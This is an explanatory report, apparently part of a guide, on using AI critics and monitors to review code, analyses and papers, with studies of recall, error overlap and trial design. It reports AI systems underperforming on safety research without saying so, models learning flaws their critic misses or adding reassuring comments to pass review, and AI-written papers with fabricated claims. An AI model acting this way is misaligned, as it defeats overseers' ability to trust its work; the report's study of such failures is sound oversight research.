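Both discriminating and critiquing generally led to better answers than generating alone. For summaries, discriminating worked better than critiquing, and the gap didn't shrink in larger models. This suggests the models could detect some flaws they didn't put into words. Discriminating also worked better for a logic puzzle, but critiquing worked better for addition and reading-comprehension quizzes.

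The gap may reflect something other than hidden knowledge about flaws. Saunders and colleagues note that a model might recognize a labeller's writing style and predict that this person's answers are often poor, which would help it discriminate but give it nothing to put in a critique. The result also dates from 2022 and comes from models trained only to imitate people, without reinforcement learning.

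Phan and colleagues found newer evidence of a similar gap. In their tests on school maths, the DeepSeek-R1 models explicitly corrected the inserted mistake less than 6% of the time, but reached the right answer far more often. The result held on newly written problems, which the models couldn't have memorized, and when the researchers hid the question so that the models couldn't just solve it again. The researchers also found a pattern of internal activity associated with recovering from a mistake without explicitly correcting it, and strengthening that activity made the models better at identifying mistakes. But the size of the gap depends a lot on the model, since Qwen3-4B explicitly corrected 42.7% of the mistakes in school maths and 81.9% in harder problems.

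Critics can also describe a flaw and approve the work anyway. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, examined 290 reviews in which Claude models had accepted faulty code changes, and found that the written feedback named the defect in 111 of them. Ghafouri read 40 explanations from models that had judged a clinical record safe and found nine that acknowledged a contradiction between the reported value and the patient's record. Some of the code-reviewing models may have decided, perhaps correctly, that the task didn't require the missing behaviour. Still, a team that sees only "pass" or "fail" misses these comments, so it is worth showing human reviewers what the critic wrote about work it approved.

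Pointing to the right place doesn't prove that a critic has detected the error. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) uses pairs of clinical notes, one with an error and one without. On one dataset, models often called both notes wrong, and in an average of 38% of those pairs they cited the relevant sentence in both. *RealCritic* (2025) warns that a correct verdict can also come with a poor critique.

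A model may fail to report a flaw that it was able to find. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so.

### Measuring how far errors overlap

A second checker is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. One measure of this is the phi coefficient, φ, which applies when each checker is either right or wrong on each item. It is 0 if the two checkers' errors coincide only as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they are always wrong on the same items. If *A* and *B* are the shares of items that each gets wrong, then

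φ = (share both get wrong − *A* × *B*) / √(*A*(1 − *A*) × *B*(1 − *B*))

Shi and colleagues found that errors correlated more strongly between Claude Sonnet and Gemini (φ = 0.60) than between people and a model (φ = 0.41). The figures for all their items give a similar φ of 0.39 between Sonnet and people working alone. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of items and people on 37.5%, so both would have been wrong on 13.0% if their errors had been unrelated. Both were wrong on 22.0%.

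If two checkers each miss 30% of the errors in a piece of work, the fraction of errors that both miss is 0.30 × 0.30 + φ × 0.21, where φ is the correlation between their misses.

| φ | Errors both miss | Errors at least one finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 91% |
| 0.41 | 18% | 82% |
| 0.60 | 22% | 78% |
| 1 | 30% | 70% |

The two middle rows are only illustrative, because Shi and colleagues measured right and wrong answers to questions, not missed flaws. They still show why pairing a model with a person can work better than pairing it with another model. People corrected more of Sonnet's mistakes than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, although people were less accurate overall.

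This advantage depends on people working independently. When people had seen Sonnet's candidate answers, they and Sonnet were both wrong on about 27.6% of items. That gives a φ of about 0.62, so their errors correlated with Sonnet's roughly as strongly as Gemini's did. As before, the comparison is observational, so seeing the answers may not have caused all of the increase.

Checkers can also share errors because they read the same misleading material. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with another kind of automatic judge. Where that judge was confidently wrong, three language models repeated its error in 218 of 252 verdicts, against an expected 121. One possible reason is that the wording of the grading criteria pointed clearly to the wrong answer. Code reviewers have the same problem when a comment misdescribes the code. Switching models may not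 help with that, but running the code might.

### Adding a second critic

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested pairs of reviews on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 had written them, and they contained 150 seeded errors in total. Two reviews by Claude, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. If the two models' misses had been unrelated, the mixed pair would have found about 64%.

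Much of the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. On the 29 items where Song could make the comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52.4% of the errors and the mixed pair found 56.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. A cheaper Gemini model did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The evidence is also weak because results varied a lot between repeated runs and because a program matched complaints to errors without anyone checking its decisions by hand.

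In the experiment, asking Claude for a second review in the same conversation worked significantly worse than asking in a fresh session, so a model reviewing its own work should probably start without the earlier discussion. Models from other companies sometimes wrongly flagged a tool or feature as nonexistent, perhaps because it was missing from their training data. These errors made up about 7% of their false alarms.

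A team could instead pay for a more thorough review by the same model. Shen and colleagues compared these options on 90 code changes that AI agents had written for Django, a web framework. All had passed the original tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Three Claude models reviewed every change at each of three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers.

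| Critic | Wrong changes accepted at low effort | At medium effort | At high effort | Average cost at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | 0.8 cents |

More effort helped every model, but Opus gained little beyond the medium setting. At medium effort, it rejected 29 of the 55 wrong changes. The published counts imply that adding a high-effort Opus review would have raised this to 31, while adding a high-effort Haiku review would have raised it to 34 for about a fifteenth of the extra cost. Haiku also rejected four of the 35 correct changes, compared with two for Opus. A difference of three changes is too small to decide between them, but it suggests trying a cheap second model before paying for more effort from the first.

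Even the pair of Opus and Haiku would have accepted 21 wrong changes. Whether a wrong change was caught depended far more on the change itself than on the model and effort setting used to review it, so every critic tended to miss the same ones. All three models come from one company, and another company's model might share fewer of these misses. The failure rates may also be too high, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the failing test may have checked something the task didn't require. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose software uses this kind of review.

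Adding more critics can help very little. Ghafouri tested six models as judges of clinical AI agents by putting single faults, such as a dose ten times too high, into correct records of the agents' work. Each judge's score was the share of faulty records it flagged minus the share of correct originals it flagged. The best judge scored 0.81, and all six combined scored only about 0.85 because their errors largely overlapped.

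Ghafouri also used a different kind of checker, which added more. It was an ordinary program that applied fixed rules to check, for example, whether the agent had looked up a laboratory result before ordering a drug.

| Fault | Found by a majority of the six models | Found by the rule-based program |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong medical code | 100% | 0% |
| Wrong unit | 100% | 30% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 85% | 100% |
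| Reported value contradicts the record | 35% | 70% |
| All eight types of fault | 87% | 71% |

The program was worse overall, but together with the models it found 97% of the faults. The combination may work less well in practice, because the program couldn't raise false alarms in this test. Ghafouri had chosen the correct records from those the program already accepted. For software, the equivalent would be automatic tests and security scanners such as CodeQL, which a team should probably try before buying a third or fourth AI critic.

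### Critics of critics

A second model can also check the first critic's complaints. Saunders and colleagues proposed training critics of critics as a future step, so that AI assistants could help people train other assistants. Wen and colleagues developed the idea in their 2025 work on recursive self-critiquing, which starts from the hypothesis that if judging an answer is easier than producing one, judging a critique may be easier than writing one, and so on for each further level of critique. Their exam-question experiment offers only limited support for one of these steps, because the people who read the AI's critiques had also seen its answers.

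A second critic can check whether the first critic's complaints are true, as the meta-verifier for DeepSeekMath-V2 did. But to find a flaw that the first critic left out, the second critic has to review the work itself, and it may have the same blind spots.

A second look can also turn a correct judgement into a wrong one. For the DeepCritic training data, Yang and colleagues had one model criticise its own critiques and kept only the solutions it ended up judging correctly, so the data can't show how often a second look introduces an error.

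Each extra check can also remove true complaints. In a hypothetical example, a critic reviews a program with 10 errors and makes 10 complaints. Six of the complaints are true, and each of those identifies a different error. Each later check keeps 90% of the true complaints and 40% of the false ones.

| Extra checks | True complaints left | False complaints left | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
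| None | 6.0 | 4.0 | 60% | 60% |
| One | 5.4 | 1.6 | 77% | 54% |
| Two | 4.9 | 0.6 | 88% | 49% |

These numbers hold only if the checks make unrelated mistakes. If the same model does both checks, the second will probably accept most of the false complaints that the first accepted, so precision will rise less.

The chain has to end with something other than another model's opinion, such as a test that runs, a source that settles the question, or a person who can judge what remains. For the file-path function, it is enough to request `/safedir_backup/keys.txt` and see whether the file opens.

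Where no such test exists, narrowing the question can help. Jin and colleagues had a model turn a disagreement about a medical image into one small visual question, such as which side of the body a finding is on. A fresh session answered that question without seeing the competing answers, and a fixed rule used its observation to decide whether to keep the original answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had approved, but it also overturned 12.1% of the right ones.

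### When a model learns to satisfy its critic

A critic used in training rewards work that it doesn't flag. The model that produces the work gets the same reward whether it avoids flaws or produces flaws that the critic misses, so training can favour hidden flaws, just as it can when people do the rating.

Suppose that 40 out of every 100 programs a model writes are flawed. Half of the flawed programs have a kind of flaw that the critic catches 90% of the time, and the other half have a kind that it catches only 10% of the time. If training makes the model write the same mix of programs as those that passed the critic, the figures change like this:

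| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Programs with a flaw the critic usually catches | 20 | 2.5 |
| Programs with a flaw it usually misses | 20 | 22.5 |
| Flawed programs the critic flags | 20 of 40 (50%) | 4.5 of 25 (18%) |

The programs have improved, but the critic has become much less useful for reviewing them. It now flags fewer than 5% of the programs, which makes the code look almost perfect, even though about 21% of those it doesn't flag are flawed.

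A critic that recommends `commonpath` for the file-path function but never checks for symbolic links could train a model to use `commonpath` everywhere and leave the symbolic-link vulnerability unfixed. Training might also reward reassuring comments in the code, since some critics accept a faulty line when a comment marks it as correct.

Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that Codex has learned to game or avoid its own checks, but they say there is no clean way to measure this. Instead, they compare how often the reviewer raises useful complaints about Codex's code and about human-written code. The rates have stayed similar, which they take as a sign that oversight hasn't weakened much. That is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison doesn't include flaws the reviewer no longer flags.

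A model that revises its work in response to its own critiques can also get stuck on an error, even without further training. Jin and colleagues ran this process for five rounds. Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and the model had approved them. Only 1.5% to 5.9% were corrected.

A model can learn to satisfy the critic used in its training, so a team that trains its own models should use a critic that played no part in the training for the final review. A team that buys a model usually can't find out which critics its developer used. If the team chooses a critic from another company, the model is less likely to have learned to satisfy it, but that critic may still miss many of the same flaws as the developer's critics.

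## Using critics on scientific analyses and papers

A failing test can settle many complaints about code. Scientific work has fewer such tests, because whether a complaint is true may depend on the study's plan or on what specialists in the field accept.

### An analysis with four planted errors

In an invented trial, researchers test whether a reading app helps eight-year-olds. They pick five of ten schools at random to use it for a term, then give the pupils in all ten a reading test marked out of 50. An AI agent receives the data and the protocol, which is the plan the researchers wrote before the trial. It writes and runs the analysis code, then reports that pupils in the app schools scored 3.7 points higher on average, that this is very unlikely to be chance, and that the app would raise reading standards across primary schools.

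Someone has planted four errors in this analysis, and a critic complains about all of them.

| Planted error | How a scientist can settle the complaint |
|---|---|
| The data file marks absent pupils with 99, and the code counts this as a score | Rerun the code without the 99s |
| The code leaves out pupils who opened the app fewer than ten times | Read the protocol, which leaves out only pupils who changed school |
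| The statistical test treats 300 pupils as independent of each other | Read the protocol to see how the researchers assigned the app, then ask a statistician |
| The conclusion covers all primary schools | Ask someone who knows how children learn to read |

Checking the coding slip takes minutes. Six of the 150 pupils in the app schools were absent and coded as 99, and the other 144 averaged 31.0. Counting the 99s as scores raises the average to (144 × 31.0 + 6 × 99) / 150 ≈ 33.7. The comparison schools had no absences and averaged 30.0, so removing the 99s cuts the app's lead from 3.7 points to 1.0.

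Rerunning the code doesn't help with checking the exclusion rule, because the code runs equally well with either rule. Only the protocol shows which one the researchers chose. The agent's rule also biases the result. Pupils in the comparison schools couldn't open the app, so the rule removes pupils only from the app schools, and those pupils are probably the less keen readers.

The complaint about the test needs both the protocol and some judgement. Pupils in one school share teachers and a neighbourhood, so 300 pupils in ten schools provide less information than 300 unrelated children would. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of unrelated children as

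*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

where *n* is the number of pupils, *m* is the number in each school, and *ρ* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between schools. With 30 pupils per school and *ρ* = 0.1, the 300 pupils are worth about 77. A statistician still has to decide what value of *ρ* is realistic and which test works with only ten schools.

The person checking the analysis can't settle the last complaint from the files, because the trial covered one age group for one term. Only someone familiar with other research on reading can say whether the gain is likely to last or to carry over to older children.

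### What 45 scientists thought of AI critiques

The most detailed comparison of AI and human criticism of papers is *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). For the study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 separate criticisms of 82 human-written papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' peer reviewers and from three AI critics, which could open supplementary files, read any submitted code and search the web.

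The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they scored its significance from 0 to 2. If the score was above 0, they judged whether the criticism came with enough evidence. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. The last column shows the share of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported.

| Source of the criticisms | Correct | Significance | Enough evidence | All three |
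|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

The AI critics were wrong more often than the best human, but their correct complaints mattered more. At these rates, an AI critique with five complaints contains on average a little under one that is false or unclear. Only GPT-5.2's lead over the top-rated human in the last column is too large to be explained by chance.

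The study design probably favors the critics somewhat. Kim and colleagues limited them to five complaints per paper, so they could leave out their weakest points, while the human reviews averaged 8.8 criticisms and sometimes included small ones. Kim and colleagues, however, describe the limit as a stricter bar for the AI. The critics also had to support each complaint with quotations, which must have helped their scores for evidence. Significance is also partly a matter of taste. When a second scientist rated 27 of the papers, the two raters agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time but on significance only 59.9% of the time.

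An AI judge was a poor substitute for the scientists. Kim and colleagues used one to build an automatic benchmark from the study, and it rated 88.9% of GPT-5.2's complaints as meeting all three criteria, compared with 60.0% for the scientists. For Gemini 3.0 Pro, the two figures were only about three points apart. The judge and the scientists may not have rated identical critiques, but a team that used this judge to compare critics would see a far bigger gap between the two models than the scientists did.

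### Complaints that miss the field's norms

The scientists also left comments, including 260 about the critics' weaknesses. The most common problem, with 54 comments, was that a critic objected to something the field accepts. For example, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not documenting its analysis well enough for outsiders to reproduce. This was true, but the expert explained that CERN keeps such details internally and doesn't expect authors to publish them. Rerunning code or reading the protocol wouldn't have revealed this practice. A young researcher, or one from a neighbouring field, could easily take the criticism seriously.

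Another 37 comments were about complaints that something was missing from a paper when it was there. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of future air pollution in China hadn't corrected for a known bias in climate models, but the study's methods section described the correction, with an equation. Searching the paper is enough to check such a complaint, although the reviewer has to know that the right search term might be "calibration" rather than "bias".

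The critics did best at work that people tend to skip. Of 132 comments on their strengths, 45 praised their checks of statistics and methods, and 28 praised their reading of the code. In one paper on neural networks for quantum physics, GPT-5.2 compared an equation with the submitted code and found that readers couldn't tell which version of the method the paper used. The expert was impressed and admitted that they don't regularly check code because it takes so long. This is encouraging for something like the reading-app trial, since a critic that reads the code has a fair chance of noticing the 99s.

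A survey at the AAAI 2026 conference, which supplied AI reviews alongside human ones, had similar results. According to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026), participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors, but thought them more likely to overemphasize minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own.

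### Three AI critics are not three reviewers

About 26% of the AI criticisms in the study by Kim and colleagues matched nothing in any human review of the same paper. Of these, 81.8% were correct, which is about the same as for the other AI criticisms, but a somewhat smaller share were highly significant. One AI critic raised about 27% of a given human reviewer's criticisms, and a second human raised about 26%. Adding an AI critic to a panel therefore contributes about as much new criticism as adding another person.

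Adding two more AI critics brings in fewer new criticisms. Kim and colleagues paired every criticism from one reviewer with every criticism from another. Both criticisms made the same point in 20.9% of pairs from two AI critics, compared with 3.4% of pairs from two humans.

Some of this sixfold difference comes from the lists' different lengths. AI critiques averaged 4.2 complaints, so each complaint had roughly 0.209 × 4.2 ≈ 0.9 matches in another AI critique. Human reviews averaged 8.8, which gives 0.034 × 8.8 ≈ 0.3 matches. By this rough measure, AI critics still repeat each other about three times as much as people do. This fits the general evidence that models share errors.

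Together, the three critics commented on the same parts of the paper as 83.0% of the human criticisms, but made the same criticism only 46.3% of the time. An editor who saw AI comments on every important section might wrongly conclude that the critics had made the criticisms human reviewers would have made.

Baumann and colleagues found similar repetition when they had AI critics review 60 papers submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference. The AI critiques of a given paper resembled each other more than the human reviews did. Some of the AI critics' questions were so generic that they would suit almost any paper. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common human phrases appeared in fewer than 1%.

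### Can critics spot a broken argument?

Several groups have measured recall by planting errors in papers. *ReviewerGPT?* (2023) describes an early test with 13 short computer science papers. Language models found the error in seven of them, according to *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025).

In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) used a language model to edit 133 published AI papers so that their results, conclusions and main findings were no longer consistent. One edit lowered a score in a table from 0.907 to 0.807, and another added a 7% improvement that no experiment had shown. They also made harmless edits, such as switching to British spelling, and then had 12 AI review setups review every version.

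In all 12, the broken logic had no significantly larger effect than the harmless edits on the number of comments about soundness, the tone or the score. All three measures did detect the change when the researchers added a comment about the planted flaw to existing reviews and lowered the scores. But the results are averages, so a few reviews may have mentioned the flaw without becoming much more negative overall. The models, such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, are also old by now.

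*ProReviewer* (2026) measured how often reviews of 115 of these altered papers named the planted error. The best system's reviews did so 27% of the time. In some of the misses, the system had recorded the error in its working log but left it out of the review, so scientists who use such a system should ask to see the log.

AI reviewers may respond more to style. Baumann and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers using each paper's AI review, with no new experiments. This raised the AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points.

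Newer models do much better on a different set of errors. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields, including genomics and econometrics. Their best critic, which used GPT-5.5 to read a paper one passage at a time while keeping a running summary, found 71.6% of the errors. GPT-5.5 found 59.8% when asked to review the whole paper in a single request.

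| Type of planted error | Found by the best critic |
|---|---|
| Flawed experiment or analysis | 85.2% |
| False claim | 83.3% |
| Faulty reasoning | 70.0% |
| Small change to a formula or number | 47.3% |

The critic did worst on formulas, which is odd because a reader can often check a formula with a calculation. The reason may be that the models ran without their reasoning mode. The high figures also call for some caution, because one language model wrote the errors and another filtered them, so they may be errors that models notice easily. The researchers checked 40 of the errors by hand and found that 33 were clearly valid.

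Neither this test nor the one by Litvak on psychology papers measured precision. Litvak's best system, also based on GPT-5.5, made 512 comments on ten papers, or about 51 per paper for a scientist to read. Running the same model three times found nothing extra. The deletions that every system missed included a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. In the reading-app trial, a critic might well flag a badly chosen exclusion rule in the report but not flag the omission if the report didn't mention exclusions.

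Nguyen and colleagues also put their tool online, where it produced 27,587 comments. Users voted on only 690 of them, liking 407 and disliking 283. An AI judge classified 38.5% of the disliked comments as false and 17.3% as nitpicks, but another 22.3% seemed to be correct points that the user didn't accept.

### What scientists do with AI comments

The largest experiment on how scientists respond to AI feedback is the ICLR 2025 trial, in which an AI commented on peer reviews written by people. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which randomly selected about half of nearly 45,000 reviews for feedback. The system looked for vague criticism, rude remarks and questions that the paper already answered. One of its models removed nitpicks from the feedback, and automatic tests blocked feedback that was unhelpful or badly formatted.

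Reviewers later revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. They adopted 12,222 suggestions, or roughly one in five or six, since the average review received three or four. Researchers who didn't know which versions had been revised found the revised ones clearer and more informative.

Reviewers who made revisions after feedback added 80 words on average. Across everyone selected for feedback, including the large majority who changed nothing, the gain over the control group was 14 words. The experiment shows that busy scientists will act on some optional AI comments. It can't show whether they found more errors in the papers, because the system wasn't meant to suggest new criticisms.

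Reviewers' accounts in *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* help explain the modest uptake. The reviewers welcomed help with clarity but doubted the feedback had much substance, and resisted it when it challenged their judgement. In one example, a reviewer wrote that a paper might not suit ICLR, and the AI feedback was a request for reasons. Such a request might produce a clearer review, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether the paper is sound.

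People may give up more of their judgement when the AI writes the whole critique. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* describes a small test in which four people rated the same paper using one ChatGPT critique. All four found this easier than ordinary reviewing, and three thought it improved the quality of their work. But two never opened the paper, so they could not have found a flaw that the critique missed. People using other aids also search less for flaws on their own, but this is an extreme case.

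One of the two who did read the paper worried that the critique could be biased. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to examine its own critique, it found no faults, although it had found at least one in each of the four human reviews.

### When an AI agent did the research

Nearly all of this evidence concerns papers that people wrote, some with errors added later. *MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) studied papers written by AI agents. It gave six research systems the questions and planned experiments from eight prize-winning machine-learning papers and asked for complete manuscripts. Three of the 48 attempts produced nothing, and eight produced manuscripts that were too short. The automated review system of a conference for AI scientists accepted 10 of the other 37.

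Three human experts then reviewed each accepted paper. They mostly recommended rejection, and their overall ratings correlated only weakly with the automated ones (0.29, which could be chance with ten papers). The correlation was much stronger for soundness ratings (0.77).

In *MLReplicate*, the experts also reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their evaluations of the papers that the automated system accepted. The abstract is easy to misread as saying 59% of the accepted papers, which is impossible with ten papers, but the results section makes clear that the figure is a share of evaluations. Reviewers of the same paper could disagree, so the share of papers with such claims may be higher or lower. The experts knew that AI had written the papers, which may have made them more suspicious. The agents also used older models, such as GPT-4o and o3-mini.

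The CycleResearcher system writes papers but doesn't run experiments, so any experimental results in its papers must be invented. Yet experts reported fabricated or unsupported claims in only 33% of their evaluations of its work, the lowest rate of the four systems with accepted papers. This suggests that even experts can't reliably recognize invented results by reading a manuscript, though the evaluations covered very few papers, and some of those may not have needed experiments.

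A scientist checking an AI-generated paper would need the files behind it. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines numbers that agents attribute to the wrong source. It uses a benchmark that releases every file from each run, so someone can trace a number in an agent's paper back to the output it came from. A critic could do much of this tracing, and the scientist could check the result by opening the file.

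None of these studies measured whether a critic helps scientists catch more known errors, like those in the reading-app trial, when they have an agent's data, code and protocol. The results on human-written papers may not apply to agents' work, because agents can make errors that can't be detected from the text alone. Suppose an agent runs 20 independent analyses of data that contain no real effect. With the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the agent reports only that one, a critic that reads the paper won't find the problem unless it asks what else the agent tried. A team that lets agents analyse data should save every attempt and give both the critic and the scientist access to the full record.

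## Testing a critic-assisted review before relying on it

A team can run a trial to find out how its own reviewers will behave with its own critic. It can't learn this from published studies, because the result depends on how good the reviewers and the critic are and on how often they miss the same errors. The trial needs work with known errors, some reviewers who see the critique and some who don't, and a separate count of the errors that the critic missed.

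Such trials seem to be rare even where the stakes are high. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) proposes that leading AI developers report the share of seeded flaws that get past both their AI monitors and their human reviewers. Outside testers have already seeded failures to see what the monitors miss, but the paper says nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers.

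### Finding work with known errors

The simplest way to make a test item is to change one thing in carefully verified work, as *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) recommends. In a corrected version of the file-path function, for example, replacing `realpath` with `abspath` would bring back the symbolic-link vulnerability and change nothing else. Each reviewer should see only one version. Giving some reviewers the correct one shows whether they reject good work.

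Planted errors can easily make a poor test. Litvak's first 100 were so basic that AI models found them almost immediately, and making harder ones required deleting text, such as a sentence explaining how a key measure was calculated. Some planted errors turn out not to be errors, as Nguyen and colleagues found when they checked a sample of theirs by hand. Someone other than the person who planted the errors should therefore check each one.

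Too many errors in one item would also make it unrealistic. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test with one clean copy of each paper and three faulty copies, each with only four errors. Ghafouri added harmless edits, such as reordered fields, to check that AI judges were reacting to the errors and not to the editing. A few such edits would serve the same purpose in a trial with people.

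Even good seeded errors test only for the kinds of error that someone thought to plant, as Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. A team can help fill this gap with natural errors from its own records of bugs that surfaced after approval. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies record which AI-generated outputs people reviewed, how much AI helped with the review, and what defects turned up later.

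The team knows only about the natural errors that someone eventually found. Work that the test treats as correct may contain flaws nobody has noticed, and a critic's valid complaint about one will look false. Someone should check unexpected complaints before marking them false. The critic may also have seen the fix for a public bug during its training.

It is best to report results for seeded and natural errors separately. If a critic finds 80% of the seeded errors but only 40% of the natural ones, the team shouldn't count on it to find 80% of the errors in everyday work.

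### Running the trial

1. Run the critic once on every item and save the critiques. Critics often write something different on a second run, and everyone needs to see the same comments.
2. Sort the known errors into those the critic flagged and those it missed. A complaint about the right line but the wrong problem doesn't count as flagging the error.
3. Assign reviewers at random to work alone, to see the critique from the start, or to save their own list of flaws before seeing the critique.
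4. Compare each review with the list of known errors. The people who do this shouldn't know which group the reviewer was in.
5. Score the critic alone, as though someone had accepted every complaint.

The sorting in step 2 also applies to people who work alone, although they never see the critique. The errors a critic misses may be harder for everyone to find, so a fair comparison has to use the same errors with and without the critic.

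Random assignment guards against the differences between groups that Shi and colleagues couldn't rule out. A team with few reviewers can have each person work in all three ways on different items, as Tufano and colleagues did, preferably in random order. The team should also expect people to drop out. Of the 82 developers Tufano and colleagues invited, 40 agreed to take part, and they finished only 96 of their 120 reviews.

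*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) also calls for comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. Medicine has a precedent. *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data*, guidance from the FDA, the US medical device regulator, lists the software's standalone performance separately from its clinical performance.

The main results are reviewers' recall on the errors the critic flagged and their recall on the errors it missed. The team should also record how many of the critic's spurious complaints reviewers accept, how often they reject correct work, and how long they take. Gan and Gan note that if the team measured only recall, a reviewer who rejected everything would appear to have perfect detection.

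A critic can also make reviewers quicker to object without making them better judges. One way to check is *d′*, a standard measure of how well someone tells two kinds of item apart:

*d′* = *z*(share of flawed items rejected) − *z*(share of correct items rejected)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. Suppose people working alone reject 50% of flawed changes and 5% of correct ones, while people with the critic reject 65% and 12%. Their *d′* values are 1.64 and 1.56, so the critic has made people object more often but hasn't made them better at telling good changes from bad. The difference between the two values is well within the margin of error, because a test with 100 flawed and 100 correct items measures *d′* only to within about 0.5 either way.

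The team must also decide in advance how to count "could not tell" answers. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) describes a forensic laboratory whose examiners unknowingly worked on mock cases, some deliberately hard. The examiners never wrongly matched or ruled out a pair of bullets or cartridge cases, but they reported an inconclusive result in 225 of the 529 comparisons that had a definite answer. Their record looks perfect or rather poor depending on whether an inconclusive result counts as a miss.

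### A worked example

In a hypothetical trial, a team collects 100 code changes. Fifty are correct, and the other 50 contain two known errors each. The critic flags 60 of the 100 errors and makes 40 spurious complaints. The team assigns 18 reviewers to each group, and each person reviews 20 changes, half of them correct. The table scales the average results to all 100 changes.

| | Alone | Critique from the start | Critique after a first pass | Critic alone |
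|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found that the critic flagged (of 60) | 34 | 54 | 53 | 60 |
| Errors found that the critic missed (of 40) | 16 | 8 | 15 | 0 |
| All errors found (of 100) | 50 | 62 | 68 | 60 |
| Spurious complaints accepted (of 40) | – | 10 | 8 | 40 |
| Correct changes rejected (of 50) | 4 | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Minutes per change | 15 | 14 | 19 | – |

Reviewers who had the critique from the start accepted 90% of its true complaints and found 20% of the errors it missed:

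0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.62

Reviewers using the critic found only two more errors than the critic did by itself. They caught 20% of the errors it missed, while people working alone caught 40% of those errors. If the reviewers using the critic had also caught 40%, the total would have been 70% instead of 62%. A manager who compared only the totals would see an improvement from 50% to 62%, with no extra time, and would probably adopt the critic.

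The reviewers usefully filtered the critique, turning down 30 of the 40 spurious complaints and rejecting fewer correct changes than the critic would have. The team should also check how serious the errors are. With the critique, reviewers caught 20 errors they missed when working alone and missed eight they had caught, which is a worse result overall if the eight are security holes and the 20 are confusing error messages.

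The group that saw the critique after a first pass did best, but took five more minutes per change than the group that had it from the start.

### How many reviewers a trial needs

The fall from 40% to 20% could be chance if the trial is small. Teams usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) while using the standard 5% significance threshold. For two shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ with average *p̄*, the number of independent judgements needed in each group is

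*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With shares of 0.40 and 0.20, this comes to about 82 judgements in each group. A judgement is one reviewer finding or failing to find one error that the critic missed, so errors the critic flagged don't count. Detecting a smaller fall, from 0.40 to 0.30, would take about 356 in each group.

Judgements by the same person aren't independent, because a careful reviewer tends to find several errors and a tired one tends to miss several. The trial therefore needs more judgements, just as a study needs more pupils when many come from the same school. In the worked example, each reviewer checks work containing eight errors that the critic missed. If a tenth of the variation comes from differences between reviewers, the team needs 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.7 times as many judgements, or about 140 per group, which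 takes 18 reviewers. The whole trial would use about 290 hours of reviewing.

Even then, the team would learn much more about whether recall fell than about how far. If they measured a 20-point fall, the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 33 points. The overall gain from 50% to 62% would be harder to confirm, because that takes 268 independent judgements per group. The 18 reviewers would make 360 judgements on all the errors, but after the same correction these count as only about 124 independent ones, which gives the team roughly an even chance of detecting the gain.

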